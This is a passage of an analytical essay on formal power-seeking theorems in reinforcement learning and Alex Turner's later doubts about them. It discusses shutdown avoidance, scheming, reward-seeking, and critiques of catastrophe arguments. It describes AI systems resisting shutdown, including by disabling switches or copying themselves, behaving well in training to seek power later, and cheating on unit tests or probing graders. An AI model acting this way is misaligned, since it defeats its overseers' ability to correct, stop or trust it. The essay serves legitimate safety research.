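Designers also don't write a separate reward for every screen, so Turner and Tadepalli consider more realistic reward functions with only four numbers, one for each type of item in the agent's inventory at the end. The first room contains only a key. There are three ways to swap the key's value with that of another item, so for positive values the guaranteed majority is three to one, down from an enormous ratio when every screen in the same game had its own reward.

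These results still concern a planner. For learning algorithms, the argument is less formal. Suppose an algorithm starts in a room with a key and can explore three more rooms, which contain a sword. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if it trains an agent to stay in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values would make the agent leave to fetch the sword. But they also say that the agent could finish with both items. If so, leaving is better for every pair of positive values, and no counting is needed. The example then shows that a competent collector of valuable things leaves the room, which is true but much closer to Omohundro's original argument than to a theorem about most goals.

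Turner and Tadepalli assume throughout that the algorithm can explore. They infer that DQN, a learning algorithm DeepMind published in 2015, is too weak to be retargetable here, because it scored zero in another group's paper and so never even obtained the key. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that did solve the game, to be highly retargetable, and write that it is "probably" good enough at exploring. They didn't test this by training Go-Explore repeatedly with the item values swapped, which would have measured the property their theory depends on. Turner had noted on the forum that researchers could run tests like this in simulated environments.

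They also exclude the reward function that gives every item a value of zero. An agent trained on it tends to stay in the first room because of the algorithm's inductive bias, its tendency to produce some behaviours over others when the rewards don't distinguish between them. Permuting four zeros changes nothing, so the theorem can't overcome that bias. The exclusion is reasonable because nobody trains an agent with no reward, but the excluded case shows that what training produces depends on more than the count of reward functions.

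From these examples, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive learning algorithms are generally more retargetable. They thought agents in 2022 could not yet learn the complicated behaviour needed to stop people from switching them off, and so were not dangerous. They expected advanced reinforcement learning to produce agents that tend to seek power "for most settings of the reward function". They label this passage as speculation, but in the paper's conclusion they drop the qualification about most settings and write that their theory suggests sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that tend to seek power over the world. Turner later doubted that the theory supports such a claim.

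### Goals that fit the training

Designers choose their reward functions, so a count of all possible reward functions includes many that nobody would use. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar, who both worked at DeepMind, consider a more relevant set, the goals that would explain what a trained agent learned to do.

The **training-compatible goal set** contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in the situations it met during training are optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end both fit the agent's behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

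Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal drawn uniformly at random from the goals compatible with its training. They then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. One action shuts it down permanently. The other actions let it reach some states that it can visit again and again, which they call recurrent states.

The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with the reward of a recurrent state. Both states lie outside the training data, so the new reward function is supposed to remain compatible with training. In this model, the agent can collect a recurrent state's reward many times, but the shutdown state's reward only once. If shutdown was optimal before the swap, it must have had the higher reward. The swap gives that higher reward to the recurrent state, so shutting down is no longer optimal. With $n$ suitable recurrent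 states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, apart from ties.

Suppose the agent can either shut down and collect a reward once, or enter one of three rooms and collect a reward there at every step. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward collected at every step is worth ten times as much as the same reward collected once. If the four states have rewards of 100, 5, 2 and 1 in some order, shutdown is optimal only when it has the 100, which is true in 6 of the 24 possible orders. Entering a room is optimal in the other 18, which is exactly three-quarters of the orders. If the rewards are 8, 4, 2 and 1, shutdown is never optimal, because collecting 4 at every step is worth more than collecting 8 once.

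Rewarding shutdown only once also removes the need for an infinitely patient agent, which the 2021 shutdown result required. Here the agent only has to be patient enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single one.

But the result requires all rewards to be zero or positive, which excludes goals that penalize each step. Designers often add a small penalty for every step so that an agent finishes quickly, and an agent whose goal came to include that penalty would have an obvious reason to shut down. The model also has only one shutdown state. With three distinguishable off states and three rooms, the guarantee would fall to an even split, as in the earlier disputes about how to count "game over" screens.

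The claim that swaps preserve compatibility needs a further condition, which Krakovna and Kramar don't list among their assumptions. For example, a robot might have walked past a basement door throughout training without ever opening it. If a swap gives the basement a very high reward, walking past the door was not optimal, so the new goal no longer fits the robot's behaviour. The swap preserves compatibility if the agent could not have reached the unfamiliar states from its training states, or if optimality is judged only among the paths it took in training. A different video game level meets the condition, but a deployed robot that can wander into new parts of a building may not.

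### An agent that stops at step 436

Both papers count parameters or goals, but the count is weak evidence about a trained agent unless training picks among them roughly evenly. A commenter on the forum illustrated this objection to the 2022 paper with a game of up to a million steps, in which the agent can stop or continue at each step. Each of the million possible reward functions rewards stopping at one particular step and nothing else.

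At step 436, one reward function favours stopping and 999,564 favour continuing. The other 435 no longer matter because their steps have passed. The game is extremely retargetable, since swapping step 436 with any later step makes the agent continue. But designers who want an agent to stop at step 436 can reward it for stopping there. The other reward functions don't prevent this, because the designers choose the reward function rather than drawing it at random.

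The example makes training look easier than it would be. An agent that began by choosing at random would receive a reward only if it continued 435 times and then stopped, which has a chance of one in $2^{436}$, so the designers would have to guide it there. But this difficulty does not depend on how many reward functions favour continuing, and an agent that kept choosing at random would stop almost at once.

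The commenter added that a room with a few extra atoms has far more possible states than the same room without them. More reward functions over exact states would therefore favour the fuller room, but nobody expects a trained agent to prefer it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's ratings provide the reward, the purpose is to concentrate training on a small part of the space of possible rewards.

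This objection succeeds against the 2022 paper's broader claims because the paper's theorem, like the 2021 theorem, counts every member of an orbit equally, regardless of how likely designers are to choose it.

Krakovna and Kramar have a better answer. Designers control what they reward, but their rewards may not determine what the agent will want in situations they never tested. The designers of the step-436 agent know what it does in the stopping game, but not what it would do in a game with different buttons. Goals that lead to the same behaviour in training may lead to different behaviour in the new game, and the designers' choice of reward doesn't distinguish between them. The commenter accepted that an even draw is a more reasonable model for this kind of generalisation than for the choice of a reward function, though still not very realistic.

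### Does training draw goals evenly?

An even draw from the compatible set is hard to believe if taken literally. If rewards can move freely among unfamiliar states without leaving the set, a goal drawn this way is arbitrary everywhere outside the training data. An agent with such a goal would learn nothing in training that carried over to new levels of CoinRun, and might head for a random patch of wall. The actual agent ran to the end of the level, which was the wrong goal but a recognisable continuation of its earlier behaviour. So the example Krakovna and Kramar use to introduce their set is also evidence that training makes some compatible goals more likely than others.

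How much this matters depends on the size of the preference. Suppose that $n$ compatible goals avoid shutdown for every one that accepts it, and that training is $w$ times as likely to pick any given goal that accepts shutdown as any given goal that avoids it. The probability that the agent accepts shutdown is then

$$\frac{w}{w+n}.$$

With three recurrent states, a threefold preference is enough to make the odds even, and with a thousand states it takes a thousandfold preference. If training favoured goals with short descriptions, and each extra bit halved a goal's chances, a ten-bit difference in length would be enough to produce that thousandfold preference. Nobody has measured the preference, $w$, for a real training process, and it might just as well be below 1, in which case the count understates the danger.

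Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that they make simplifying assumptions, including that the agent learns a goal at all and that this goal is chosen at random, and they ask for research into how likely these are to hold. *The Veto Variable* (2026) fairly describes their result as replacing the idealisation of optimality with another, compatibility with training. It also treats it as an open empirical question whether today's most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as a cost.

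A different defence is the claim that training itself favours goals that lead to power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), co-written by Richard Ngo, the critic of reasoning from optimal policies, considers a highly capable AI system that has already acquired some broad goal its designers didn't intend. Such a system would behave well as long as it expected people to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would strengthen the goal that had motivated it. After training, when the system noticed that its circumstances had changed, it would seek power more openly.

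This argument avoids the counting problem because it proposes a mechanism by which training could select such goals instead of drawing them at random. But it applies only to a system that already has a broad goal and understands its own situation. Whether training produces such systems is a separate empirical question that the theorems don't help answer.

Some later formal work avoids distributions over goals as far as possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) works in abstract decision theory, and argues that results which rely on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment can give only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense. It finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but argues that the claim may predict little, because in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options. For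 example, one job might offer more money and another more free time, and each would help with goals that the other would not. According to the paper, the thesis is likely to be more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, presumably because an option that lets an agent achieve almost anything is easy to rank above the rest.

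## Why did Alex Turner come to doubt what his theorems show about trained agents?

Turner himself came to doubt the theorems' use of a reward function to represent what an agent wants, a step that comes before any counting of goals. In training, reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust a neural network, and in 2022 he concluded that the resulting network need not want what the reward function describes. He still regards the proofs as correct, but between 2022 and 2024 he stopped believing that they help predict how trained systems will behave.

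### A change of priorities

In a September 2021 interview on AXRP, Turner already called maximising an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the properties people want from a very capable AI system. But he based this view on the power-seeking paper, so he was still treating the theorems as a warning about machines people might build.

Early in 2022 Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, brought Turner a different way of thinking about the problem. Pope asked why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves by directly stimulating their brains' reward circuitry. They know better than anyone how to do it, and evolution can't have prepared them for that temptation. Turner gave the idea about a 5% chance of being a short path to solving alignment, and decided that was enough to risk some of his reputation on it.

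Turner described the episode in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), which he wrote as he left Oregon for a research post at Berkeley. He listed among his mistakes working on comfortable problems with clear boundaries, because it felt good to prove new theorems whether or not they mattered for alignment. He thought he should have stopped working on power-seeking "way earlier". He was still proud of both NeurIPS papers, and he no longer found instrumental convergence mysterious, as he had in 2019.

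A reader at DeepMind asked Turner why he wished he had stopped. Turner asked the reader to imagine someone looking back and saying that alignment might not have been solved without his work on power-seeking. That didn't sound to him like something that would happen, though he added that it's easy to belittle research this way. The reader found the story plausible, since people might use the formalism to design systems without power-seeking incentives. The paper was also useful for persuading reinforcement learning researchers, who took a formal NeurIPS paper more seriously than Omohundro's essay.

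At this point Turner was mostly worried that the work was unimportant. The argument that it was misleading came a few weeks later.

### What reward does in training

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, asked what reward does inside a learning algorithm. His main case was the policy gradient, a family of methods in which a neural network takes in a situation and gives a probability for each possible action. Write $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, the agent acts, receives a reward $R$, and the algorithm then changes the network. For a task that lasts one step, the change is

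$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The gradient, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more likely in that situation. The learning rate $\alpha$, a small number, and the reward $R$ both scale the step. Doubling the reward doubles the step, a reward of zero leaves the network unchanged, and a negative reward makes the action less likely.

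PPO, a later method that became standard for language models, replaces $R$ with an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. To get that estimate, it normally trains a component to predict future reward, but it uses the prediction to set the size of the updates, not to choose actions.

So reward is only a multiplier in the formula. The rule makes rewarded actions more likely, but it does not require the network to represent reward or to choose actions in order to get it.

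Because of this, an agent can learn something very different from what its reward function describes. The example below extends a case in Turner's essay, in which the goal happens to be the only red object the agent sees in training. A robot enters a room with two objects and takes one. In every training room, the objects are a red trophy and a blue ball. The reward is 1 for taking the trophy and 0 for taking the ball.

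The robot's network has two weights, one for redness and one for trophy shape. It scores an object by multiplying each weight by how strongly the camera registers that feature, then adding the results. If the trophy scores $x$ more than the ball, the robot takes the trophy with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. Suppose the camera registers redness as 3 and trophy shape as 1.

Both weights start at zero, so the robot is equally likely to choose either object at first. Taking the ball earns no reward, so the weights don't change. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first time the robot takes the trophy, the algorithm adds 0.15 to the colour weight and 0.05 to the shape weight. This raises the chance of taking the trophy next time from 50% to 62%. After about 150 rewarded choices, the weights are close to 1.5 and 0.5. The robot then enters a new room, where the trophy is blue and the ball is red.

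| Room | Trophy's score | Ball's score | Chance of taking the trophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training room (red trophy, blue ball) | 5.0 | 0 | 99.3% |
| New room (blue trophy, red ball) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.8% |

The robot earns almost all the available reward in training and almost none in the new room, even though the reward function is the same and the optimal policy takes the trophy in both settings. In the training rooms, "take the red thing" and "take the trophy" earn exactly the same reward, so the reward couldn't determine which one the robot learned. That depended on the camera, which isn't part of the reward function.

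More training of the same kind would make things worse, because every update raises the two weights in the same three-to-one ratio and makes the robot more certain to take the red object.

### From the update rule to what an agent wants

Turner illustrated the general idea with the example of a person eating pizza. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led the person to eat it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". If the person had been thinking "this will be so rewarding", that thought would grow stronger instead. Training can therefore produce someone who cares mainly about reward, but it does so most directly if the person already makes decisions in order to get reward.

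He applied this to an AI system whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a trash can. While it works, the network is presumably processing information about trash, so the button presses strengthen trash-related habits. If the system later worked out that the button changes it, Turner saw no reason for it to press the button itself, since that would make it press the button more in future without putting any trash away. He suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" makes people assume that the agent must want it.

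His title covers two claims. One is that trained agents won't mainly value their own reward signal. The other is that a reward function is a schedule for changing the network, rather than a ranking of outcomes from better to worse like a utility function.

The second claim weakens the theorems more than the first, because they never assumed that an agent wants the reward signal itself. In the candy game, an agent whose reward function favours chocolate goes for the chocolate. But the theorems apply to a trained agent only if it ranks outcomes as its reward function does, including outcomes it never met in training, and the robot in the table does not.

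Turner had two answers to the objection that training, by keeping whatever earns high reward, selects for agents that try to earn it. First, evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who care about many other things, so selecting for something doesn't in general produce an agent that aims at it. Second, training that selects for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching the goal or reaching red objects.

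The evolution example shows at most that the general rule has an exception. (Turner later complained about people who argue from "ML training is like evolution" without showing that the same causes apply.) The second answer is better because it follows from the update rule, and the robot is an example of it.

Turner himself had raised another objection in 2021, when he told Richard Ngo that researchers often use algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. In the 2022 essay he explained why this doesn't help, using the example of value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each estimate from those of neighbouring states. With a discount rate of 0.9, a single reward of 100 that lies ten steps away is worth about 35 now. Once the updates have carried that value back to the agent's current state, the agent will pass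 up a reward of 10 in a neighbouring state and head for the larger one.

Turner wrote that if people learned like this, the algorithm could force them to become drug addicts. A sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would raise the value of every step toward it, so they would have to go. People avoid this because they never try the drug. Convergence proofs typically require the learner to try everything, but a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. So the guarantees don't carry over to the real world, which is close to what Ngo had told Turner.

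### Where the argument is weaker

Turner's evidence about people is less clear than his pizza story suggests. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. His example was getting the reward of pizza without eating any. In a footnote, he conceded that most people would probably choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. He did not think that pleasure was the same as the brain's reward signal, and said he didn't know how the two were related. Still, on the most natural reading of his test, many people would count as reward optimisers at least some of the time.

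The original version of Turner's essay said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he noted that this isn't true of policy gradients in general, and rewrote the essay to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain situations.

The equation refers only to the action. Which parts of the network change, and what those changes do in a new situation, depends on how the network already works. So anyone who says that a system rewarded for tidying comes to care about tidying, or about reward, is guessing about how networks learn. Turner admitted that he wasn't sure his own picture was right, but it seemed to him better founded than the usual one.

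His argument also relies on instrumental convergence. He expected an intelligent tidying agent to leave the button alone partly because pressing it would turn it into an agent that no longer tidied. He wrote that the same reasoning holds for most goals an agent might have learned. In a footnote he quoted Pope's remark that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people changing its values in ways it didn't endorse. Pope described this as convergent power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

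So the essay doesn't undermine Omohundro's argument, since an agent that has learned to care about tidiness can't tidy when it is switched off, whatever its reward function was. But it no longer follows that we can predict how such agents behave by counting reward functions. We would have to know which goals training produces, and whether it produces anything as definite as a goal.

### Was the mistake as common as Turner thought?

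Turner wrote that any reasoning that assumed reward optimisation was now suspect until someone supported it in another way. Ngo replied in the comments that this was much too strong. He had reached a similar view some years earlier, and had written that an objective function is powerful because it shapes an agent's motivations, not because it defines them. He thought fewer people were making the mistake than Turner believed, and asked whether the essay led to any specific disagreement with a detailed threat model by another researcher, Ajeya Cotra. Turner said he had considered looking for disagreements in her post but decided it would be better to present a new way of thinking than to tell people they were wrong.

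Ngo also objected to Turner's advice to stop looking for reward functions that are safe to maximise and focus on building good thinking into the agent. He wrote that good thinking may be the only goal in theory, but better reward functions are one of the few ways to reach it. Turner answered that he had little idea how to improve a reward function for that purpose, because nobody knows which rewards produce which kinds of thinking. Both points are true, and Ngo's is more useful if the aim is to train a system rather than understand one.

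Others said the point wasn't new. Evan Hubinger and Chris van Merwijk had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which discusses how a trained system can end up with a different objective from the one its trainers used. Hubinger said the paper was extremely explicit that nobody knows how to train an agent that really optimises a specified reward function. Van Merwijk thought it contained the basic idea of Turner's essay. Turner replied that the paper still called reward an "objective", which was the habit he wanted to break. After rereading a related post, he later accepted that at least some researchers had understood the point.

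Much of this argument was about credit and wording, but it shows that the difference between a reward function and a trained agent's goal was in print some months before Turner's first post on power-seeking.

A later commenter, who had been around the field since 2016, explained how people could know the update rule and still reason badly. Researchers had for years described policy gradients as making rewarded behaviour more likely, and PhD students had programmed the algorithms themselves, but people confused two phrases. A policy that is *optimised for* a reward has gone through a process that tends to raise that reward, while a policy that is *optimal for* it can't be improved on. The theorems are about optimal policies, and the robot in the table was optimised for its reward but isn't optimal for it in the new room.

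The same commenter warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that, because an update rule merely makes some actions more likely, it can never produce an intelligent system that pursues goals. Turner's argument does not rule out that it could.

### Agents that plan

The robot in the example reacts to what it sees without predicting what will happen next. The more substantial replies concerned systems that use a model of their environment to search for a good plan. If the search ranks plans by reward, the system does pursue reward in a plain sense.

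The extreme case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner accepted from the beginning that AIXI would maximise reward, and wrote that it would kill people and wirehead itself forever under almost any reward function. But he thought AIXI had no practical relevance, because nobody can compute it and, as far as he knew, no real training process approaches it.

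AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and similar games, is a harder case. It combines a trained network that evaluates positions with a tree search that explores possible moves. The writer Gwern argued that, given enough time, such a search corrects the network's mistakes and converges on the true game tree, where the rules determine who has won. On this view, the network only saves time, and the system as a whole pursues the reward. Programs of this kind were known for giving up pieces or territory when ahead, because their reward depended on winning and not on the margin.

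Turner disagreed because he thought that a network trained on reward, combined with a search guided by that network, might still pursue something that had correlated with reward in the past, such as capturing pieces. He would have agreed if most of the system's strength came from searching over the reward itself, but he pointed out that AlphaZero plays extremely well with the search turned off.

Gwern is right about the limit, and Turner is right that no real program searches long enough to reach it. But their disagreement matters less for the power-seeking theorems than the fact that AlphaZero tries to win the game on the board and has no plan for altering the computer's record of who won. Turner's first claim, about the reward signal, therefore holds for AlphaZero. His second claim is doubtful, because the rule "1 for a win, 0 for a loss" describes the program's goal well. It's reasonable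 to treat the reward function of such a planner as its goal, as the theorems do.

In September 2023 Turner added a note to the top of the essay, limiting it to policy gradient methods in which the agent has no explicit model of its environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Further down he had written that his second claim should hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute local updates, but the narrower scope in the note is safer to rely on. It covers the methods that companies mostly used to train language models at the time, but not AlphaZero or other systems that search for rewarding plans.

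In 2024, a commenter predicted that advanced systems would combine learned habits with this kind of direct search, and that most of the danger lay there. Turner asked why anyone should expect direct search to start working at scale when it hadn't before. His objection relies on an engineering forecast that direct search will keep failing at scale. If that forecast is wrong, the theorems become more relevant again.

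### From "super strongly" to "irrelevant"

Turner's opinion of the two NeurIPS papers fell in stages, and for a while he rated them very differently. In February 2023 he posted the second paper, which replaces optimality with retargetability, on the forum. He wrote that the first paper makes the mistake about reward "super strongly". He thought the second made it less, partly because he had edited it after noticing the problem, and that it had a real chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes. But whenever he imagined sharing the result, he felt it would only make people's worries about utility maximisation worse. He was still proud of the first paper and thought it was well written within its scope. By then he had added a disclaimer to its arXiv version.

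Turner then added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* on 16 May 2023. He called the post beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims", but practically irrelevant to alignment. He objected that it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do, and he expected it to harm the intuitions of researchers who hadn't already absorbed his essay on reward. He put a longer version of the warning on his June 2021 post about the NeurIPS results, adding that reward functions are not goals, that real-world policies are not optimal, and that reward usually serves to compute updates to the network. In both warnings, he still recommended the second paper as a more realistic treatment.

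Turner had dropped that exception by March 2024, when he published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited both NeurIPS papers as his qualifications.

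In the post, Turner mainly criticised a counting argument about scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The argument is that many goals would lead a system to scheme and few would lead it to be honest, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner relied on a rebuttal by Pope and Nora Belrose, who pointed out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks can't generalise.

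Their example was addition, which can be illustrated with single digits. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits and 19 possible sums. Suppose a network has learned the right answers for 90 pairs. Each of the other ten could still get any of 19 answers, so $19^{10}$ functions, or about six trillion, fit the training data perfectly. Only one of them adds all 100 pairs correctly. If training were equally likely to produce any of these functions, a network would have almost no chance of learning to add. But in experiments with four-digit numbers, networks do learn to add pairs they haven't seen. Training evidently favors some functions over others, so we can't predict what a network will learn just by counting the functions that fit its training data.

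The same objection applies to the power-seeking papers when people use their counts of reward functions to predict what training will produce. The objection doesn't affect the theorems themselves or show that the predictions are false.

In 2024, Turner said that he wasn't arguing that alignment is easy, only that he had stopped believing certain arguments that it is hard. He also limited his claim to models that companies train mainly to predict text, then adjust lightly with reinforcement learning from human ratings. A commenter asked about using very long reinforcement learning on the outcomes of varied tasks instead, until the system learns to pursue specific results in many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. "You train for agency, you might well get agency," he wrote, though it still wasn't obvious to him that disaster would follow by default.

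Bostrom had written in 2014 that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. Turner also called this nonsense, saying there was not a single case of anyone training an artificial system that intentionally did so. Another commenter replied that Bostrom had been describing algorithms that learn to estimate the value of different states, not REINFORCE or its descendants. That is a fair defence of Bostrom's description, but Turner was still right that learning to estimate value doesn't by itself make a system try to seize its reward signal.

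In October 2024 Turner, by then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote a retrospective on all his research. He was happy and proud about the 281 theorems in his dissertation, and thought the papers had brought rigour to a discussion that had been informal. But he said the papers treat reward as the agent's goal and assume, without stating it, that the reward function describes something desirable to the agent. He wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the first NeurIPS paper so that it would stop misleading people into thinking optimal policies are practically useful for predicting what reinforcement learning will produce.

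Retraction would be odd, since journals and conferences normally retract results that are wrong or dishonest, and Turner thinks these are neither. He objects to how people use the results, and he is mostly right when the system learns by policy gradients. But he goes too far when he calls the work irrelevant, because trained planners exist and a learned goal can give an agent the same reasons to stay switched on as a specified one.

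### Do trained models seek reward?

Since 2025, researchers have had better evidence on the first of Turner's two claims. Olli Järviniemi, who had praised the 2022 essay in LessWrong's annual review, withdrew his review and later restored it with a clarification. He still agreed that it isn't true by definition that trained systems pursue reward, but he now thought various forms of reward-seeking very likely. His example was Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 Anthropic model that sometimes cheated on unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. A model can cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem.

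Cheating of this kind has at least two possible explanations. One is that similar tricks earned reward in training, so the model learned them. Turner had made this point in 2024 about a well-known OpenAI experiment, in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Training had directly rewarded the circling, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a system would decide on its own to pursue reward. The other explanation is that the model learned something more general, such as finding out how its work will be judged and then satisfying the judge. Such a model should also invent new tricks for tests unlike any it has met, whereas a model that learned only specific tricks should cheat mainly where those tricks work.

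Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, widened the hypothesis in January 2026 to cover what it calls fitness-seekers. These are possible AI systems that aim to do well by whatever standard their training and selection apply, and reward is one such standard. The broader category avoids some of the dispute about the word "reward", but it describes a threat to look for and doesn't measure how common such systems are.

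Stronger evidence would have to come from behaviour that can't easily be explained by tricks the agent has already learned. Suppose an agent taking a test of its hacking abilities breaks into a computer outside the test to find out how the scorer works.

If an agent studied how its grader works, that would be hard to explain as just a set of useful habits, because an agent doesn't need that knowledge to do a task, only to be sure of getting credit for it. It wouldn't quite be reward-seeking in Turner's sense either, because a test score need not lead to any update of the network. The agent might care about the score for its own sake, or it might have learned that studying the grader helps it complete tasks. But if researchers found a trained system behaving like this, Turner's confidence in 2024 that no such system intentionally pursues its reward would look less justified.

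We would learn much less about the theorems from such a finding, because pursuing high scores is one goal, while the theorems compare one reward function with all the others in its orbit. Breaking into a computer to learn how the scoring works would be a means to that goal. Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on counting reward functions, would lead us to expect this from a capable agent with such a goal.

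Evidence of reward-seeking could still remove one of Turner's reasons for setting the theorems aside. An agent that reliably worked out what its reward function favoured, and pursued it even in unfamiliar situations, would be closer to the optimal policies in the proofs than the robot that learned to take red objects. Researchers would then have to show that the agent planned well enough to count as nearly optimal, and that its environment had the right symmetries. Evidence against reward-seeking, such as the robot walking past the trophy in the new room, wouldn't refute the theorems, because taking the trophy is still optimal and the theorems don't cover training.

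## Do the theorems support the claim that AI systems would disempower humanity?

Even if Turner's theorems hold for the AI systems that companies will build, they would supply only one step of a longer argument for catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith gave a leading version of that argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In outline, he argues that people will be able to build very capable systems that plan and pursue goals, and will have strong incentives to do so. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to deploy. Some of the flawed systems will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity has permanently lost control of its future. Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10%.

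The theorems bear mainly on the claim that such systems will seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites the NeurIPS paper in support of this claim, as a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. In his June 2026 critique, the philosopher David Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs but asks whether they are enough for the risk argument, which he thinks requires much more than people usually mean by instrumental convergence.

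### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims. **Goal Realization** is the claim that certain things, such as power, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. **Goal Pursuit** is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit** is the claim that such agents would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

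Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Pursuit doesn't follow from Goal Realization, and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is even harder to establish. Most people pursue money to some extent, but few rob banks and almost nobody tries to take over the world, partly, Thorstad thinks, because most people find the prospect unappealing.

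The bank example is less of a problem for the theorems than for the informal argument. A reward function in Turner's model covers everything the agent cares about, including its moral objections. If an agent hates robbing people, its reward function assigns low reward to states in which it has robbed someone, and its optimal policy does not rob the bank. Counting reward functions therefore already counts what agents would do all things considered, as long as they are optimal. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepted that results of this kind establish Goal Pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not for gaining power.

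The theorems don't measure how much more POWER an action seeks. They apply equally to an action that might lead to one extra room and one that might lead to control of a continent.

Even Goal Realization is open to dispute. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and argues that neither of two existing accounts, one based on probability and one on fit, supports the dangerous version of the thesis. This objection matters less for the theorems because they define success as total reward and compare the totals.

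### From avoiding shutdown to controlling people

Thorstad accuses the NeurIPS paper of premise shifting, meaning that it argues for a different conclusion from the one the risk argument needs. Its most striking result concerns shutdown. Thorstad thinks shutdown belongs later in the argument, where the claim that a machine would resist it answers the objection that people could switch off a machine that was trying to disempower them. This reply assumes that the machine wants to disempower people, so it can't be evidence that machines will want to.

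The shutdown corollary also covers agents with harmless aims, such as one whose only goal is to keep making coffee. If such an agent resists shutdown, it takes some control away from whoever could turn it off, so even a harmless goal can lead to a conflict.

Still, that conflict falls well short of the loss of all human control. An agent might stay on by disabling one switch, by copying itself to another computer, or by being so useful that nobody wants to turn it off. The corollary gives no reason to expect world takeover rather than any of these. As Thorstad notes, it would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit if agents regarded completely disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown. Whether they would depends on how determined people are to switch them off and what else they could do to prevent it. The model doesn't include people, so it can't be used to determine either.

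Turner and colleagues tried to close this gap with their conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad considers two ways to defend it. Agents may need resources to keep their options open, and they may need to take those resources from people who might otherwise close those options. He replies that disempowering people could also close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This reply is weak, because an agent in control of everything could keep people around and would lose only the options that require people to be free.

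The other defence is that the theorems show agents seeking power, and power over people is a kind of power. Thorstad has a better answer to this one, which is that an agent seeks power in the paper's sense when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals. An agent that wants to save the whales or benefit humanity does that too.

One agent can gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney imagines a group of people ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that any of them could get different toppings by asking. Each can bring about any possible outcome, so by his definition each has absolute power. He expects one agent's gain in power to be at least partly another's loss when agents want different things and won't give way. People and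 a badly designed AI system might well be in that position, but Tarsney leaves it to others to work out formally when seeking power requires disempowering another agent.

Turner and colleagues never presented the theorems as a complete argument for catastrophe, so the charge of premise shifting is fairer against people who cite the paper as support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit than against the paper itself.

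### Dreamland

Thorstad also asks whether the danger would last once engineers knew about it. In the NeurIPS paper's map, an agent can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room or shut down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland, where the agent can stay in any state or move to any other but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

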